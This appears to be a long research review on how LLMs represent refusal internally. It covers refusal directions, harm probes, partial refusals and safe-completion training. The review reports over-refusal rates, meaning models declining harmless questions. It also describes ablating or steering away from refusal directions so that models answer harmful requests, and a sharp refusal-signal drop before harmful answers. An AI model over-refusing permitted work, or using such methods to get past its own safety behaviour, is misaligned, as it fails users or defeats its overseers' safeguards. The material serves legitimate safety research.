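Comparing refusals is cleaner when the prompts are nearly identical. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 groups of four prompts, with the same topic and format within each group. In a group about finding a phone number, for example, one prompt names a target that doesn't exist, so the model can't know the number. Another names a real but sensitive target, so the model shouldn't give the number. Each has a matching control prompt that the model should answer.

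The researchers studied Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each that they had trained on both kinds of refusal. They computed one difference-in-means direction for knowledge and one for safety, each between the refused prompts and their controls. At the layer where the two directions were closest, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models.

The paper also reports that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line halfway between them. This figure follows from the cosine and makes the overlap look greater than it is. For two directions of length 1 with cosine $c$, the projection is $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, which is 0.94 when $c$ is 0.75 and still 0.71 when the directions are at right angles. The cosine is more informative, and two directions with a cosine of 0.75 can still differ considerably.

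The overlap is also uneven. A classifier trained to tell unsafe prompts from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate at telling unanswerable prompts from theirs. A classifier trained on the unanswerable prompts and their controls was only 58% to 63% accurate on the unsafe set, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Son and colleagues suggest that the safety direction captures more of the shared refusal signal. The classifier trained on unanswerable prompts may rely on signs that a name is fictional, which wouldn't help it spot unsafe requests.

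In the "commit-then-specify" account, the model first commits to refusing, and features in later layers then determine whether the grounds are missing knowledge or safety. The refusal directions are most similar in the early to middle layers, which fits this account. But they are never identical, so the model has some information about the grounds from the start.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) adds a third cause, ambiguity. It uses "abstention" for any reply that withholds an answer, whether the question is ambiguous, beyond the model's knowledge or in conflict with human values. Its pairs of prompts also differ only in the part that gives a reason to abstain. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because several films have that title, and adding "2006" makes it clear.

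The researchers computed one direction for each cause from 64 pairs and steered Qwen3-4B, mostly in its reasoning mode. In some middle layers, adding any of the three directions made the model abstain on more questions that it should have answered, and subtracting it reduced abstention. Each direction also affected abstention for the other causes, so the three directions share a component, as their cosine similarities also indicate.

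Directions from the matched pairs had consistently larger effects than directions from separately collected datasets. In the other studies, part of what looks like a distinct refusal direction may therefore be a difference between datasets, and the low cosines among the 11 directions may partly reflect where the prompts came from. Some difference between causes remains with the matched prompts of Itai and colleagues and of Son and colleagues, so dataset differences are probably not the whole explanation.

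### Enough, spare or different

The counts of one, five and 11 directions measure different things. Wang and colleagues found that one direction is enough to control refusals of harmful requests. Wollschläger and colleagues found five directions, at right angles to one another, that each control such refusals. Both findings can be true of the same model, because one direction can be enough even if others also work. The 11 directions came from 11 sets of prompts, so 20 sets would have produced 20 directions.

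How many of the directions differ in effect depends on which effect a study measures. Nearly all of them look alike if the study only measures whether a steered model refuses. They differ more when researchers examine the effects of ablating them or the wording of the replies.

| What an extra direction may carry | Support | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Strong for refusals of harmful requests | The model can still refuse after losing one direction |
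| Reason for declining | Good, partly from matched prompts | Some kinds of refusal survive when others stop |
| Style of reply | Strong in Gemma, weaker in Llama and Qwen | The model gives a different excuse |
| Topic | Weak | Untested as a way to refuse one topic and answer another |

Separate directions for different reasons to decline come closest to giving finer control over what a model refuses. With the harm direction ablated, Gemma answered most harmful requests but still declined many that were unclear or beyond its abilities. This allows control over which whole requests the model refuses, based on why it should decline them.

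It would help little with the phishing request, because the explanation and the bank email share a topic and the model has no reason to decline the explanation. A direction would have to make the model refuse the email and still give the explanation, and none of these studies has shown one that does. Each of their prompts calls for a single decision to refuse or answer, and their labels apply to the whole reply.

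## Refusing one part of a request while answering another

The argument for whole refusals also assumes that a model uses its projection onto the refusal direction once, at the decision position, for the whole request. But each part of a request might have its own score along that direction. If one request has parts that score 0 and 2, and another has parts that score 1 and 1, both average 1. A model that used only the average would treat them alike, even though the first request pairs a harmless task with a harmful one.

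The logistic curve from the earlier example, with $k = 4$ and $\theta = 1$, turns these scores into chances of refusal:

| Scores of the two parts | Average | Chance of refusal from the average | Chance of refusing each part from its own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% and 98% |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% and 50% |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 50% | 98% and 2% |

If each part had its own score, the model would nearly always answer the harmless part and decline the harmful one. The last two columns use the same direction, threshold and curve, so the limit comes from combining the scores into one number before the model starts its reply, which a single direction doesn't require.

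### Ways of pooling

Projecting each token's activation onto the direction gives one score per token, and pooling combines these scores into one number. Besides the plain average, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes several pooling methods for monitors that label a whole exchange as harmful or not. One is a weighted average in which each token's weight grows exponentially with its score. Scores of 0 and 2 have the same plain average as scores of 1 and 1, but their weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so their weighted average is 1.76 instead of 1. The weighted average therefore distinguishes concentrated harm from evenly spread harm. It doesn't show which part is harmful, because scores of 2 and 0 also give 1.76. Taking the maximum score has the same problem.

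The activation at the decision position varies along more than one dimension and isn't literally an average of this kind, so it could also contain information about which part of the request is harmful. The model also computes new activations for every token of its reply, so the design doesn't force it to decide only once whether to refuse, although training might lead it to work that way.

### What a partial refusal requires

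To answer the phishing request by explaining the warning signs and declining to write the bank email, a model would probably need to do three things:

1. **Tie the harm to a part.** The harm lies in writing the email. Topic words are a poor guide here, since the word "phishing" appears only in the harmless half.
2. **Keep that link until the reply reaches the part.** The explanation may take several hundred tokens, and the model needs the information at the end of it.
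3. **Let the refusal signal rise and fall.** The signal should be low during the explanation and high when the model turns to the email.

Suppose the user also asks how to report a phishing email. The signal would then have to fall again after the refusal. With a threshold of 1 and made-up projections, the reply could go like this:

| Stage of the reply | Refusal projection | What the model writes |
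|---|---|---|
| Decision position | 0.2 | Opens with the explanation |
| Explanation | 0.2 | Lists warning signs |
| Start of the second task | 1.8 | Declines to write the email |
| Start of the third task | 0.3 | Explains how to report phishing |

A model that recognizes the email as the harmful part but loses track of this while answering might explain phishing well and then write the email. A model that keeps track but can't lower the refusal signal again would stop after declining. The order of the tasks also matters, because a model that has to decline the first task must recover from that refusal before it can help at all.

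### Tying harm to part of a request

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) applied a probe for employment scams, a classifier trained on activations, to each token of a prompt and coloured each word by its score. High scores tended to fall on manipulative phrases and scam-related keywords. A harm signal can therefore differ between words of the same prompt, but this evidence comes from illustrations on harmful prompts. A probe that relies on keywords could also give its highest score to the harmless half of the phishing request.

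Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, ran a larger test on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo-3 7B. The test used probes trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts by the activation at the last prompt token. The probes missed some harmful requests when Doda embedded them in longer misleading text. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed prompts, and every time the probe gave a high score there despite a low score at the last token.

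This result is weaker than it looks, because flagging a prompt whenever any token scored high caught every harmful prompt but also flagged every harmless prompt from XSTest. In Llama, the highest token score in a harmless prompt averaged 0.998, while the last token's score averaged 0.229. The probes were trained only on last-token activations, so at other positions they may respond to something unrelated to harm.

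A model of the whole sequence of activations flagged 97% to 98% of the embedded harmful requests, compared with 64% to 87% for the last-token probes. It also flagged only 6% to 15% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while the probes flagged 23% to 36%. Earlier tokens therefore hold useful information about harm that a last-token probe can miss. But the sequence model gives one score per prompt, so it can't identify which part is harmful either.

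Harmfulness may also come from a phrase rather than a single word. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) intervened on the activations of single tokens and of groups of tokens. Copying one token's harmless activation across a whole group had a significantly smaller effect. The paper concludes that no single token carries all the information behind a harmful reply.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compared several token positions in single-task requests and found that activations group by harmfulness most clearly at the last token of the request. In a mixed request, it might be possible to measure harmfulness in the same way at the end of each part. Activations at the end of the question about recognising phishing can't reflect the request for the bank email, because it comes later, but activations at the end of the email request can reflect both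 parts. If the harmful task came first, it could raise the harm score at the end of a harmless second task, so experiments would need to try both orders.

### Topic and requested operation

The two halves of the phishing request share a topic but ask the model to do different things. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested how much the topic and the requested action each matter when a model decides whether to use a tool. Each prompt gave the model a web address and asked it to use the page for a harmful task. The model could call a tool to fetch the page or reply without fetching it.

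The researchers split each request into a harmful topic, a requested operation, and a modifier that makes the request more specific, such as "step by step". They used a language model to replace the topic or operation with something neutral, or to remove the modifier. They then tested all eight combinations on seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

Neutralising the operation changed the rate of tool calls by 19.1 percentage points on average. The effect was 7.8 points for the topic and 7.1 for the modifier. These figures come from 86 requests for which a separate model judged all three components correctly identified. The full set of 147 gives nearly the same effects, and its average call rates show how the components combine:

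| Topic | Modifier | Neutral operation | Harmful operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Removed | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Neutral | Kept | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| Harmful | Removed | 84.8% | 66.3% |
| Harmful | Kept | 81.6% | 48.8% |

A harmful topic lowers the call rate by less than 2 points when the operation is neutral, but when the operation is harmful, it lowers the rate by 8 points without the modifier and 22 with it. The models seem to respond more to the combination of topic and operation than to the topic alone. Six of the seven models also called the tool on at least 99.7% of requests that kept the harmful topic but asked for something protective or educational.

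This sensitivity would help a model distinguish a request to recognise phishing from a request to write a phishing email. However, the effect of the operation ranged from −6.1 points in Mistral 7B to 40.1 in Llama 3.2 3B. Neutralising an operation also changes the wording and sometimes makes the request sound less natural, so the 19.1 points don't isolate the effect of harmful meaning.

The study also measures only one decision per request, so a lower rate of tool calls for harmful operations doesn't show that a model can treat two operations in the same request differently.

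Nawal and colleagues also looked for the operation's effect inside the models. They computed a direction from the difference between harmful and neutral operations at the last input token. Removing this direction raised the rate of tool calls on new harmful requests in four of the seven models, by 2.0 to 9.5 points more than removing a random direction. In some models, removing it also affected requests with neutral operations, so the direction isn't specific to harmful operations.

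### Keeping the link until it matters

A model can encode that a prompt is harmful without that information determining its reply. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a classifier reading the last input token at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet running or skipping a single later layer could turn a safe reply into a harmful one, or a harmful reply into a safe one.

The researchers also copied the layer-16 activation from a harmful request into a run on a harmless prompt. This changed how the answer framed a refusal but did not replace the harmless task with the harmful one. The activation may carry a general signal about refusing, while the model gets the task from elsewhere. If so, the model could apply that signal to the wrong task in a mixed request.

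A reasoning model has another way to keep the link, because it can write it down. *Beyond a Single Direction* studied how written reasoning and activations together determine refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The model normally refused all 100 harmful test requests. The researchers steered it away from refusal and varied what happened to its reasoning:

| Steering during the final answer | Written reasoning | Requests answered |
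|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original, kept fixed | 39–43% |
| Away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Written again under steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

The original reasoning helped maintain the refusal, since steering had a larger effect without it. Reasoning from a steered run was enough to change about half the outcomes even after the steering stopped. The study covers only one model and didn't test which statements in the reasoning affect the outcome.

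For the phishing request, the model could write in its reasoning that the explanation is fine but the email is not. Every later token could attend to that sentence, so the decision would still be available after a long explanation. Unlike a single pooled score, a sentence can also specify which task to decline. It is unknown whether models use their reasoning this way, because each test request called for only one decision.

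The model would have to judge each part in its reasoning before it committed to refusing or answering everything. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied when models commit. They gave 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts to four reasoning models. Each model wrote five passages of reasoning per prompt and five replies per passage. Replies to the same prompt varied less in how far they complied when they also followed the same passage, so the models had not always settled the outcome before they started reasoning.

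The researchers then took 32 prompts for which the choice of passage made a large difference and let the models continue from the first sentence of a passage, the first two, and so on. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome often became fixed after one sentence. For one prompt, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS 20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

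A model that commits in its first sentence has had little chance to consider the parts of a request separately, while one that commits gradually has more. But the prompts were selected because the reasoning mattered, so they don't show how often either pattern occurs.

### A refusal signal that changes over time

For chat models that don't reason first, Yamaguchi and colleagues place the decision to refuse at the boundary between the prompt and the reply. This is close to assuming that a model reads its refusal signal only once. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* provides some support, because the first few tokens were usually enough to identify a refusal. Across seven models, checking only the opening of the reply preserved refusals about as well as checking the complete reply.

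This works when the expected reply is either a refusal or an answer, as it was for the prompts in that study, but not when a reply helps first and declines later.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, measured a refusal score at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. Their probe projects each token onto a single direction and passes the result through a logistic curve. On harmful requests, the score in several poorly aligned reasoning models rose gradually, levelled off, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the reply. These models then tended to answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop, and in some the score rose at the end.

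The drop occurs at the template tokens that close the reasoning. Yin and colleagues traced it to a small share of the attention heads, whose output to the residual stream lowers the score. Suppressing these heads made the models refuse more often, so the drop contributes to the harmful answer. A reading along one direction can therefore change greatly within a few tokens, and the change can affect what the model does.

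But this isn't a refusal of one part of a request. The signal falls when it should stay high, and the measurement ends before the reply begins. Yin and colleagues also left out ambiguous answers because they thought a good model "should either provide a clear refusal or a helpful answer".

The meaning of the score in the middle of the reasoning is also uncertain. The researchers trained the probe at the final token, on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so it might partly track harmful subject matter. If it does, the score would stay high for as long as the reasoning discussed that subject matter. Doda's false alarms show that a probe can give misleading scores at positions where it was not trained.

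Refusal signals also come and go in diffusion language models, which fill in a reply over repeated steps instead of writing it from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) tracked the probability of refusal words, rather than projections, in two such models. The signals were often active at some point even when the final answer was unsafe, and the paper suggests that competing continuations overshadowed them. It averaged the signal over the first 16 positions of the reply, which could hide a signal that is strong for one part of the reply and weak for another.

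*Beyond a Single Direction* steered at every token, and Nawal and colleagues removed their direction at every token, so neither study can show whether the natural signal varies within a reply. The 2024 experiments had the same limit. Suppose the projections during three parts of a reply are 0, 2 and 0, and the threshold for refusal is 1. Adding 2 at every token gives 2, 4 and 2. If the projections had been 0 throughout, it would give 2, 2 and 2. All of these values are above the threshold, so the model would probably refuse throughout in both cases.

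### Refusing and complying in the same turn

The tool-use study also shows that a model can refuse a harmful request in writing and still call the tool in the same turn. This happened in 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool for a harmful request. When Nawal and colleagues steered along a direction for written refusal, the rate of tool calls changed in four models, by −71.4 to +11.9 points relative to a random direction. Written refusal and tool use are therefore linked, but the link differs greatly between models.

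In these turns, the model is inconsistent because it refuses a harmful task but also complies with it. In a component-level refusal, the model has a good reason to treat two tasks differently.

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, showed models earlier exchanges in which every answer began with a fixed phrase, then made a harmful request. Some models kept the phrase even when they refused, while others dropped it. In at least some models, then, a refusal can leave another pattern from the conversation in place. This is a milder kind of mixture, though, since copying an opening phrase is much easier than completing a second task.

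### Testing component-level refusal directly

No published study appears to have tested whether models refuse individual parts of a request by tracking these signals through a mixed request and scoring each part of the reply. Models trained to give partial answers would suit this experiment because it needs replies that decline one task and complete another.

Researchers could start with requests for three tasks on one topic, such as recognising phishing, writing an email and reporting a scam. In one version the email would impersonate a bank, and in another it would warn customers about phishing. The harmful task would come first in some requests and second or third in others. For each request, they would measure the harm signal at the end of each task's wording and the refusal projection at every token of the reply. They would sample many replies and grade the three tasks separately.

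A rise in the projection during the refusal might only reflect words such as "I can't" that the model has already written. To rule this out, the researchers could insert the same explanation of phishing into the reply in both versions and compare the projections at the last token before the model turns to the email. Because the replies would be identical up to that point, any difference would have to come from the request.

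With the explanation inserted, three accounts predict different results for the version with the bank email:

| Account | Projection during the explanation | Projection just before the email | Projection at the start of the reporting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal signal applies to the whole request | High | High | High |
| The refusal signal follows each task | Low | High | Low |
| Something other than this direction makes the model decline the email | Low | Low | Low |

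Measurements alone wouldn't show that the signal causes the partial refusal. To test this, researchers could give the model a request with three harmless tasks and steer it towards refusal only as it starts the second. If the model declined that task and then completed the third, a single direction would be enough to make it refuse one part of a request. If it refused both the second and third tasks, the direction could start a refusal partway through a reply, but stopping the steering would not be enough to end it.

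## How training shapes the refusal direction

Training could cause a model both to refuse whole requests and to have a single refusal direction. This is an alternative to the last premise of the argument for whole refusals, that models refuse whole requests because of that direction. Safety datasets typically pair each harmful request with a reply that declines all of it, often in much the same words. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that 1,922 of the 2,163 replies in one such dataset open with a stock refusal and then give reasons. A model could learn from these replies to decline whole requests whatever its internal geometry, and their uniform wording might also concentrate refusal in one direction.

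Ablation experiments show that the refusal direction helps cause refusals, but they can't settle whether having one direction instead of five makes a model refuse all or nothing. A better test is to change the training and see whether the geometry of refusal and the model's behaviour change together.

### From a repeated opening to a direction

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) tries to derive a model's refusal geometry from the updates that training makes. The derivation uses only the first token of each refusal. To choose that token, the model takes the dot product of its final activation at the decision position with the output vector of every token in the vocabulary. A larger dot product gives a token a higher probability.

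Suppose the training reply starts with token $r$. Training tries to raise the probability of $r$, and the change in the final activation that does this fastest points along

$$w_r - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the output vector of token $k$ and $p_k$ is its current probability. The activation should move towards the refusal token's output vector and away from the average output vector of the tokens the model currently expects.

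For example, take a vocabulary of three tokens, "I", "Sorry" and "Sure", with output vectors $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$, $(0,\ 1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 0,\ 1)$. For some harmful request, the untrained model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Training on a refusal that starts with "I" pushes the activation along $(0.9,\ -0.1,\ -0.8)$, and training on one that starts with "Sorry" pushes it along $(-0.1,\ 0.9,\ -0.8)$. If every refusal starts with "I", the pushes for different requests point in similar directions. If the openings vary, the pushes spread out but still share a component away from "Sure".

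Training changes activations by changing the weights, so Labunets also made one tiny weight update per example and measured how far the activations moved. In a middle layer of OLMo 2 1B Instruct, which has 16 layers, updates on refusals moved the activations along the difference-in-means refusal direction, while updates on random English words or compliant answers moved them the opposite way.

The main axis of the updates only partly matches the refusal direction, with an average absolute cosine of 0.56, or an angle of about 56 degrees. The match is also weaker evidence about the direction's origin than it may seem, because Labunets computed these updates on a model that had already learned to refuse. If such a model uses a direction to control refusal, any update that makes refusal more likely will probably move activations along that direction, however it arose.

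Among the released checkpoints of the same model, the base model rarely refused, and removing its difference-in-means direction had almost no effect. A working refusal direction was present after the first stage of chat training, and the later stages barely changed it. This is consistent with the weak precursor of refusal in OLMo-3's base model. But the checkpoints differ in both data and training method, so comparing them can't establish which property of the training created the direction.

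### Stable rank

To compare how concentrated the updates and the refusal activations are, Labunets uses a measure called stable rank. Put the vectors for all the prompts into the rows of a matrix $M$. Then

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}$$

Stable rank is the total squared length of the rows divided by the largest part of that total that lies along any single direction. It equals 1 when all the rows lie along one direction, and it is higher when they spread over more directions.

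Take four vectors of length 1, so the total squared length is 4:

| Arrangement | Most that one direction accounts for | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All four point the same way | 4 | 1 |
| Three point one way, one at right angles | 3 | 1.33 |
| Two point one way, two at right angles | 2 | 2 |

In plain words, the prediction is that the more often one opening token recurs in the training refusals, the fewer directions the updates will occupy. Labunets first proves this for the list of opening tokens alone. Give each token its own axis, and let $E_r$ be the matrix whose rows mark the opening token of each refusal. For $N$ refusals, of which $c_{\max}$ start with the most common token,

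$$\mathrm{sr}(E_r) = \frac{N}{c_{\max}}$$

The stable rank of 80 refusals is 1.33 if 60 of them start with "I", and 16 if they use 16 openings five times each. It depends only on the share of refusals that use the most common opening, so ten refusals with six different openings have a stable rank of 2 if five of them start with "I".

The updates themselves should be more concentrated than this, because they share a push away from compliance. In the three-token example, one refusal that starts with "I" and one that starts with "Sorry" give $E_r$ a stable rank of 2, but the two pushes have a stable rank of only 1.52.

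The proof also doesn't guarantee that variety in the final layer reaches the middle layers, where the refusal direction has its largest effect. Labunets proves a limit on how much the stable rank can change between layers, but assumes that every prompt passes through the same linear map. For a map fitted to the real model, the limit would allow the stable rank to rise or fall by a factor of more than 200, so the argument has to rely on measurements.

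### What varied openings changed

Labunets first varied the openings without training the model, pairing 80 harmful prompts with refusals whose openings came from pools of 1 to 16, and computed the push on the activations in each case. More openings raised the stable rank in layers 7 to 15. At the final layer the increase soon levelled off, as expected from the shared push. At layer 7 the stable rank was on average 2.3 times as high as at layer 15, so the variety carried over to the middle of the network.

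In the stronger test, Labunets paired 40 ordinary chemistry questions, which the model would normally answer, with refusals. Labunets made versions of this data whose refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings in equal numbers, and trained a separate copy of the model on each version. Labunets then compared the first checkpoint of each copy that refused at least 60% of the questions.

For each question, Labunets subtracted the average harmless activation from the activation at the decision position. The stable rank of these differences rose with the number of openings, most clearly in the middle and late layers. The models trained on more varied openings also kept more of their refusals when Labunets removed a single direction.

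The questions were the same each time and none was harmful, so different kinds of harm can't explain the change in rank. The wording of the refusals is the likely cause, although the copies needed different numbers of training steps to reach 60%. Every copy also started from a model that already had a refusal direction, so the experiment shows that training can reshape the geometry but doesn't show how it first forms.

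A low stable rank also doesn't show that a model has only one refusal direction. Labunets measures the differences from the harmless average without subtracting their mean, so if refused prompts lie far from harmless ones and close to each other, the stable rank will be near 1 even when several directions can each cause refusal. The evidence covers one small model, a few dozen prompts per test and supervised training, in which the model imitates written replies. Labunets doesn't extend the derivation to reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model's own replies.

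Even so, the result counts against the fourth premise. The training replies were all refusals, whether they opened in one way or in 16, so the geometry changed even though the model was trained to decline in both cases. A higher stable rank therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to decline only part of a request.

The same calculation suggests how training on partial refusals might work. Suppose a training reply to the phishing request explains the warning signs and then declines to write the bank email. Its first token is an ordinary helpful opening, so training on that token would not push the decision position towards refusal. The push would come later, at the token just before the reply declines the email. Labunets computed only first-token updates, so this later push is an extrapolation. If it holds, a single direction could take effect partway through a reply, as refusing only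 part of a request requires.

### More directions and other training methods

Training can also leave a model with several directions that each cause refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a training method meant to spread refusal over multiple directions. In three models trained this way, the researchers added the directions one at a time to the activations of harmless requests. In each model, four to six directions reduced the share of requests the model answered to below 80%, including two or three that reduced it to below 10%.

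The number of effective directions therefore depends partly on training. But each of the strongest directions makes the model refuse almost everything, much like directions that activate shared refusal features. If refusal were indiscriminate because a model had only one direction, these models should be more selective, but they showed no sign of that in this test.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The first trains the model to imitate example replies. The second trains it to imitate replies that follow written reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third, preference optimisation, trains it to favour a better reply over a worse one.

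In all three models, each training method produced a different refusal direction. The directions from plain imitation and preference optimisation were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training on reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the gap between activations for harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle layers after training with the first two methods, but grew gradually through the network after training on reasoning.

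Models trained on reasoning also over-refused less than those trained by plain imitation: 43% against 60% for Llama, 1% against 36% for Gemma and 24% against 62% for Qwen. This would be expected if training shapes both geometry and behaviour, but it doesn't show that either change caused the other. Nguyen and colleagues used a different set of prompts for preference optimisation, so comparisons with that method vary the data as well as the training. They also detected over-refusal by phrase matching, which can miss soft refusals.

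### Training on reasons instead of stock refusals

Kim and Kim varied the replies more directly. They split each training refusal into a statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. They then trained base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only the replies to the harmful requests.

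The test used harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to blow up a balloon. The table gives the share that each model answered:

| Model | Statement only | Statement, then reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 40% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 52% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 47% | 71% |

Training on reasons alone reduced false refusals in every model. Reasons that named the requested action reduced them further, and Llama trained on these reasons answered 75% of the harmless questions. Compliance with directly harmful requests stayed between 0% and 6% in all conditions. It rose slightly for Llama and Mistral on one of the two harmful test sets, but that increase mostly disappeared when GPT-5.1 judged the replies instead of Llama 3.3 70B.

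Further experiments with Llama suggest that repetition is part of the problem. The model answered 65% of the harmless questions when Kim and Kim put no statement before the rationales, and 40% when they used the original refusal statements. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale gave 45%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Using 15 different refusal statements gave 55%, and moving the original statement to the end of the reply gave 56%.

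These results fit Labunets's argument that a repeated opening concentrates what the model learns. But varied statements did not eliminate the gap, so the refusal wording or its position probably matters too.

A fixed opening may also tie refusal to particular words. Kim and Kim added the statement only when a training request contained a chosen keyword. With "shoot" as the keyword, the share of harmless "shoot" questions that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%. The result for "money" is less clear, because the share of harmless "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 36% with "money" as the keyword, but also fell to 42% with a different keyword.

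Kim and Kim measured how uncertain the model was about its first token and which words in the prompt affected that uncertainty. Both describe how the output depends on the input, not how the activations are arranged, so they don't show how this training changed the refusal direction.

One indirect hint comes from an existing method that reduces false refusals by removing a single vector. It yielded no suitable vector in the models trained on reasons alone, because every candidate changed the models' other outputs too much. Refusal in these models may no longer lie along one separable direction, or the method's way of finding candidates may not suit them.

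The judge also counted partial refusals of harmless questions as refusals. Under a more lenient rubric, the Llama model trained on reasons answered 81% of XSTest questions instead of 71%, so about one reply in ten counted as a refusal only under the stricter rubric. The study shows that the form of training refusals affects which requests a model refuses, but none of its tests used mixed requests, so it doesn't show whether a model can refuse one part of a request.

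### Rewarding partial answers

OpenAI's safe-completion training provides a more direct behavioural test because it rewards replies between refusal and compliance. According to Yuan and colleagues, the model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply $i$ as

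$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

where $s_i$ is safety and $h_i$ is helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. A reply can be helpful by doing the task or by offering a useful alternative. Because the scores multiply, a seriously unsafe reply earns nothing however helpful it is, and a safe but useless reply earns little.

With made-up scores, the four replies to the phishing request might receive these rewards:

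| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Full compliance | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| General answer to both parts | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Help with recognition only | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The formula has no term for the parts of a request, but refusing only the unsafe parts can score highest because it gives all the help that is safe.

For the evaluation, another model graded the helpfulness of safe replies from 1 to 4. A bare refusal gets 1, and general safety advice gets 2. A reply gets 3 if it partly addresses the request or offers concrete alternatives, and 4 if it addresses the request fully. Both the general answer and the help with recognition could score 3, but so could a refusal with a good alternative, so the average score doesn't show how often a model refuses only one component of a request.

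Yuan and colleagues tested about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four replies to each. They paid particular attention to dual-use requests, where the same information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The cleanest comparison is between two models with the same architecture, pretraining and other chat training, one given refusal training and the other safe-completion training. On dual-use requests, the safe-completion model was safer, and its safe replies were slightly but significantly more helpful. On malicious requests, it was about as safe as the other model and scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on the four-point scale.

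Among released models, GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer on dual-use requests than o3, an earlier OpenAI model with refusal training, but the two models also differ in many other ways. In both comparisons, each model's average helpfulness covers only its safe replies, so the averages are based on somewhat different sets of prompts and answers.

Human reviewers compared the controlled pair's replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, with similar safety ratings (0.90 and 0.87).

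In one example, o3 supplied technical figures for setting off fireworks when the request sounded neutral, but refused outright when a request for the same information sounded more malicious. GPT-5 declined to give the figures in response to the neutral request, but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

Such replies show that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can respond to a request without fully answering or refusing it. The controlled pair strengthens this evidence, because a change in safety training shifted replies away from hard refusals while the architecture stayed the same. However, the fireworks reply is closer to giving less detail than to refusing one part of the request, since the user asked for a single set of calculations.

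Yuan and colleagues report the models' behaviour but not their activations, so these results don't show what the models' refusal geometry looks like. A model could give partial answers with one refusal direction or several, and those answers might also depend on its written reasoning. Before replying in the fireworks example, GPT-5 lists in its reasoning what to withhold and what to offer.

The August 2025 paper appears to be OpenAI's fullest account of safe-completion training so far. *ALTSTEER* (2026) has a similar aim, but proposes steering a model towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing its decision about whether to refuse. This treats refusing and helping as separately adjustable. However, the steering is applied to a model that has already been trained, so it doesn't show what safe-completion training changes inside a model.

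### The missing before-and-after comparison

No published study appears to have measured refusal directions before and after safe-completion training. The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues comes closest, but it doesn't include training on partial answers.

Such a study would need to separate two things that can easily change together: how training replies open and how much of the request they decline. Researchers could train four copies of one open base model on the same mixed requests:

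| | Same opening every time | Varied openings |
|---|---|---|
| **Declines the whole request** | Copy A | Copy B |
| **Declines only the harmful part** | Copy C | Copy D |

The replies for C and D would start with the same openings as those for A and B, such as "I can't help with all of this", but continue differently. If repeated openings are what concentrate refusal, A and C should both have a low stable rank. If C learns to help with the harmless part, and ablating one direction stops it from declining the harmful part, then a single refusal direction can support partial refusals. If C learns partial refusals only by developing additional directions on which they depend, the fourth premise would look stronger.
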